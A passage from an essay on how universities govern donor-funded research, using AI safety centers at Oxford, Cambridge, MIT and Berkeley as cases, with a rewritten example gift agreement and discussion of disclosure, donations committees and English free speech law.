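A California rule also generally requires researchers at Berkeley and the other University of California campuses to declare any personal financial interest in a private funder of their projects. A professor who owns shares in the company paying for her laboratory would have to disclose them. But the disclosure covers her finances, so it would not reveal that a donor had a seat on a hiring panel.

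Publishing a gift agreement would show readers what control it gives the donor. In 2018, George Mason's Faculty Senate passed motions asking the university's leaders to let faculty review every restricted gift agreement before it took effect, and to publish it in an online database within 30 days afterwards. The review matters more than the database, because readers of the database would find a donor's veto only after the contract was signed. Cabrera, then the president, conceded that "greater transparency is needed".

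Disclosure also depends on somebody reading the documents. Florida State signed its Koch agreement in 2008, but it caused a scandal only in 2011, when two professors wrote about it. The George Mason contracts became public after students had pursued them for years. Few gifts attract that much attention. MIT's reviewers looked at about 750 gifts in a six-month trial in 2021, according to Reif's *Future of gift acceptance*. At that rate, if MIT published the terms of every gift, a volunteer spending 15 minutes on each would need about 375 hours a year, or more than nine working weeks.

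Oxford has fought against disclosing even donors' names. Cherwell's *Lack of transparency* (2025) cites an openDemocracy investigation that found Oxford had accepted more than £106 million in anonymous donations, the most of any university in the Russell Group of leading British research universities. One was a £10 million gift for a center named after the poet Nizami Ganjavi. Oxford refused to identify the donor, arguing that naming one anonymous donor would deter others and that some of its competitors are not subject to freedom of information law. Cambridge warns its donors that the case for keeping a gift confidential may weaken over time, and its standard terms let the university decide what to release.

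### Donations committees

A donations committee decides whether a university should take a particular person's money, so it mostly deals with objections to donors themselves, such as those critics raised against Stephen Schwarzman and Jeffrey Epstein. It may also catch bad terms in a gift agreement, but how well it does either depends on its powers.

Under the University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009), a committee that includes five academics and up to two outside experts decides whether a gift breaks the university's guidelines, though it may refer a case to the university's Council. The committee declined 12% of potential donations in 2021–22, according to Cherwell, so its approval is more than a formality. But about 700 organisations can skip the review for sums of up to £5 million, and Oxford will not name the companies on its pre-approved list.

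At Cambridge, a committee advises the vice-chancellor on gifts above £4 million. The vice-chancellor is a member, but an outside member chairs its discussions of donations. The University of Cambridge's *Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs* assigns it questions of ethics and reputation but leaves risks arising from the purpose of research to other university bodies. The committee might therefore not object to a gift that would pull much of Cambridge's AI research toward one donor's concerns, provided the donor was respectable.

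MIT set up an interim committee in 2019 and later made it permanent. Faculty members hold two of its six seats, and it advises the provost, who also chairs it. The treasurer, the general counsel and the vice president for fundraising came up with the compromise over Epstein's money. The treasurer's office now has a seat on the committee, and the other two offices advise it. The new process adds the provost, a vice president for research, two professors and a written record of each decision, any of which might have stopped the earlier arrangement.

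One part of the MIT process fits AI safety particularly well. MIT's *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021) list questions for faculty and staff to consider about gifts from individuals, and apply the same questions to foundations whose money comes from "a single person, couple, or nuclear family". Staff who follow the guidelines would therefore examine a grant from Good Ventures much as they would a personal gift from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

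| Rule | Does it bind? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|
| AAUP principles on outside funding | No, advice | Each university |
| UnKoch My Campus's model policy | No, a proposal | Each university |
| George Mason senate motions, 2018 | No, requests from faculty | The university's leaders |
| MIT's gift committee | Advises | The provost, who chairs it |
| Cambridge's committee | Advises on gifts above £4 million | The vice-chancellor |
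| Oxford's committee | Decides | The committee, or Council if it refers the case |
| English free speech law | Yes | The regulator and the courts |

Faculty votes can be as weak as advisory committees. At Western Carolina University, the Faculty Senate voted almost unanimously against a Koch-funded center, but the administration ignored the vote. The faculty then wrote new rules for approving centers, too late to affect that one.

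### What English law now requires

Since August 2025, English universities have had stronger legal duties to protect lawful speech. The Office for Students, their regulator, gives examples of reasonable steps in *OfS publishes free speech guidance as polling shows one in five academics*, including not requiring applicants for academic jobs to show commitment to a viewpoint. Florida State's 2013 promise to recruit professors "who support" the Koch Foundation's objectives would be very hard to defend in England.

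In *Higher Education*, the education secretary, Phillipson (2026), set dates for enforcement. A complaints scheme opened on September 1, 2026, and covers applicants for academic posts as well as staff, according to Doyle Clayton's *The OfS free speech complaints scheme*. A candidate who believed she was denied a job because of a donor's views could now complain to the regulator, though she would still need evidence. From April 2027 the regulator will also be able to fine universities for breaches. The maximum fine will be £500,000 or 2% of income, whichever is higher, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS free speech complaints scheme to start in September*. That would be £20 million for a university with an income of £1 billion.

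However, enforcement has started badly. The regulator fined the University of Sussex £585,000 in 2025, and a court overturned the fine in April 2026, partly because it found the decision biased. The regulator revised its guidance that August, according to Bates Wells' *OfS revises freedom of speech guidance following Sussex v OfS*.

The law also does not cover a donor's decision to stop funding a center, which is where AI centers are most exposed. Suppose a researcher criticizes the foundation that pays for her center. She has a good complaint if her head of department drops her to please the foundation. But if the foundation declines to renew its funding and everyone's contracts run out together, the university has done nothing to her, and the foundation has no duty under the law. The government has also not brought the Act's overseas funding rules into force, so universities do not have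 to report foreign gifts under them.

### Changing how the money arrives

Other safeguards concern how a center is funded. Several independent funders or an endowment can protect it from the loss of one donor, but not from its own university.

An intermediary can separate a donor from researchers by choosing which researchers to fund. The Leverhulme Trust does this in effect. Its founder, the soap manufacturer William Lever, died in 1925, and its trustees picked the Cambridge AI center through a competition. Intermediaries set up for other reasons may not provide this separation. American donors to Cambridge usually give through a charity called Cambridge in America, mainly for tax reasons, and its trustees consider the donor's wishes when they allocate the money. An intermediary can also hide a donor's identity. Oxford accepts gifts through donor-advised funds only if both the committee's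 chair and the chief fundraiser know who the donor is.

A fixed end date protects a university from having to fund a subject after scholars have lost interest in it, but it also puts pressure on researchers by making them fear they won't get the next grant.

### One gift, rewritten

Suppose a software founder offers Cambridge £10 million over five years for a center on AI safety. She has a particular professor in mind as director. The table compares her lawyer's draft with terms a careful university could propose in reply. Both are invented.

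| Clause | Donor's draft | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research showing the need for strong controls on advanced AI | Research on the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them, whatever it concludes, with an alternative use if the subject disappears |
| Director | The donor's chosen professor, and the donor approves any successor | The university appoints every director under its ordinary rules |
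| Advisory board | Five members, one of them the donor; the board must agree on the yearly research plan | The university appoints all members, and the board only advises; the donor may attend one meeting a year, with no discussion of staff or candidates |
| Payment | £2 million each year, if the donor is satisfied with the last report | £4 million on signing and £2 million at the start of years two, three and four, with no test of satisfaction |
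| Publication | The donor sees drafts 60 days in advance | The donor sees papers when the public does |
| Disclosure | Both sides keep the terms secret | Elected faculty read the agreement before signing; the university publishes it within 30 days |
| Delay | No term | The donor may recover unspent money if the university has not appointed a director within 18 months |
| End | The donor decides on renewal during year five | The donor says by the start of year four whether she will renew; a reserve pays salaries for six months after the grant ends |

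Under the original draft, the university could not treat the money as a donation, because the donor would control the choice of a later director and see results early. The donor also could not avoid central review by paying in instalments, because Cambridge counts the total pledge. The vice-chancellor would decide whether to accept the gift, on the advice of the donations committee.

The donor has only one of the five seats on the advisory board, but the board "must agree" on the research plan. If that means unanimity, as it did at Florida State, she has a veto. Even under majority voting, she would hear about plans before they were settled, and the director would know her reaction. In the new version, she still meets the researchers and learns what her money is paying for, which is probably what most donors want from a board seat.

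The payment clause has the largest financial effect. For example, the center might employ 12 researchers on three-year contracts, each costing £70,000 a year. Under the draft, if the center spends everything it gets in the first year and the donor then stops paying, the university owes two more years of salaries, or £1.68 million. Cambridge's procedures warn against this and suggest waiting for all the instalments before hiring, offering one-year contracts that depend on the next payment, or having the department carry the risk.

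The new schedule makes a better option possible. If the center spends about £1.36 million a year, it will have £2.64 million left when the second payment falls due, enough to run for nearly two more years if the payment never comes. By the start of year four, the whole £10 million has arrived and the donor has nothing left to withhold. The university can then invest £2.5 million to endow a permanent post, which would provide £100,000 a year at a 4% payout. The remaining money covers years four and five and leaves about £680,000 for the six months after that.

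The clause on delay comes from Yale's mistake, and it also protects the center from its own university. Oxford froze hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute while a large part of the institute's grant was unspent. A university that would lose the money by failing to appoint a director has a reason to appoint one quickly. A stronger clause would also cover posts that fall vacant later.

UnKoch My Campus's model policy is stricter. It lists 18 grounds for refusing a gift, and the donor's draft would fail on six, including her influence over the board and her right to withdraw. The rewritten version would still fail on one, since the donor can recover money if no center opens. That seems too strict, because the term protects the purpose of her gift without giving her any say over scholars. The policy would also bar gifts for new programs if the money doesn't cover indirect costs, such as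 administration and buildings. The Leverhulme Trust expects universities to contribute to those costs, so the Cambridge center it funds could have failed this test.

The rewritten agreement doesn't affect the donor's most important choice, which was to come to Cambridge because she admired a professor there who shares her worries about AI. The university may have good reasons to appoint him and may follow its ordinary rules in doing so, but she would not have offered £10 million for a center led by a skeptic. The university could instead announce the money and invite competing proposals, as the Leverhulme Trust does. She might agree, or she might take the gift to a university that already employs someone like him.

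The new terms reduce researchers' fear of not being renewed but do not remove it. If a researcher sees a 10% chance that a critical paper would lose her a two-year contract worth £100,000, her expected loss from publishing is £10,000. Six months' pay from the reserve would cut that to £7,500. The holder of the endowed post would risk almost nothing, so the center would have at least one person who could safely publish the paper, unless the university chose someone who would never want to.

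### Would strict rules drive donors away?

A donor who dislikes these terms can give to an independent institute, which has no faculty senate and need not publish its contracts. Universities worry about losing donors this way, as Oxford's defense of anonymous giving shows. The Canadian Association of University Teachers argues in *Guiding Principles for University Collaborations* (2012) that a university is better off without the money than with a deal that turns it into a research outpost for outside interests.

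AI safety donors can fund groups outside universities instead. Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit, has received more from Coefficient Giving than Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) has. The governance team at the Future of Humanity Institute left Oxford to become a nonprofit. In 2022, people who had done their doctorates at Berkeley founded two other independent groups, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety.

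None of this shows that rules against donor control drove anyone out. The governance team left because of a rule on second jobs and administrative overhead, and a donor's offer to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project fell through because of Oxford's procedures. Open Philanthropy funded centers at Oxford and Berkeley for years with no known right to approve their staff. A university that hired people and processed grants quickly could probably refuse every donor veto and lose few AI safety donors.

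Some donors would still leave, and that is not always a loss. UnKoch My Campus complains that research gains credibility from a university's name, even when the donor has shaped it. If the same donor pays for the same research at an independent institute, readers can judge it as they would any think tank's work. But the researchers are worse off. The English complaints scheme covers universities and their colleges, so a researcher at an independent institute in London could not use it, and an institute that depends on grants can rarely offer a permanent post.

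CAUT's answer is easiest to accept in subjects with other sources of money. When Open Philanthropy made its founding grant to CHAI, it knew of no other funder that would consider paying for the center soon. A university that rejected such a grant over its terms would probably have had no center.

Some centers combine the two models, as CHAI does with the help of the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. This lets a center recruit quickly and keeps its professors under university rules, but a donor who could not influence a hire at the university might be able to influence one at the nonprofit.
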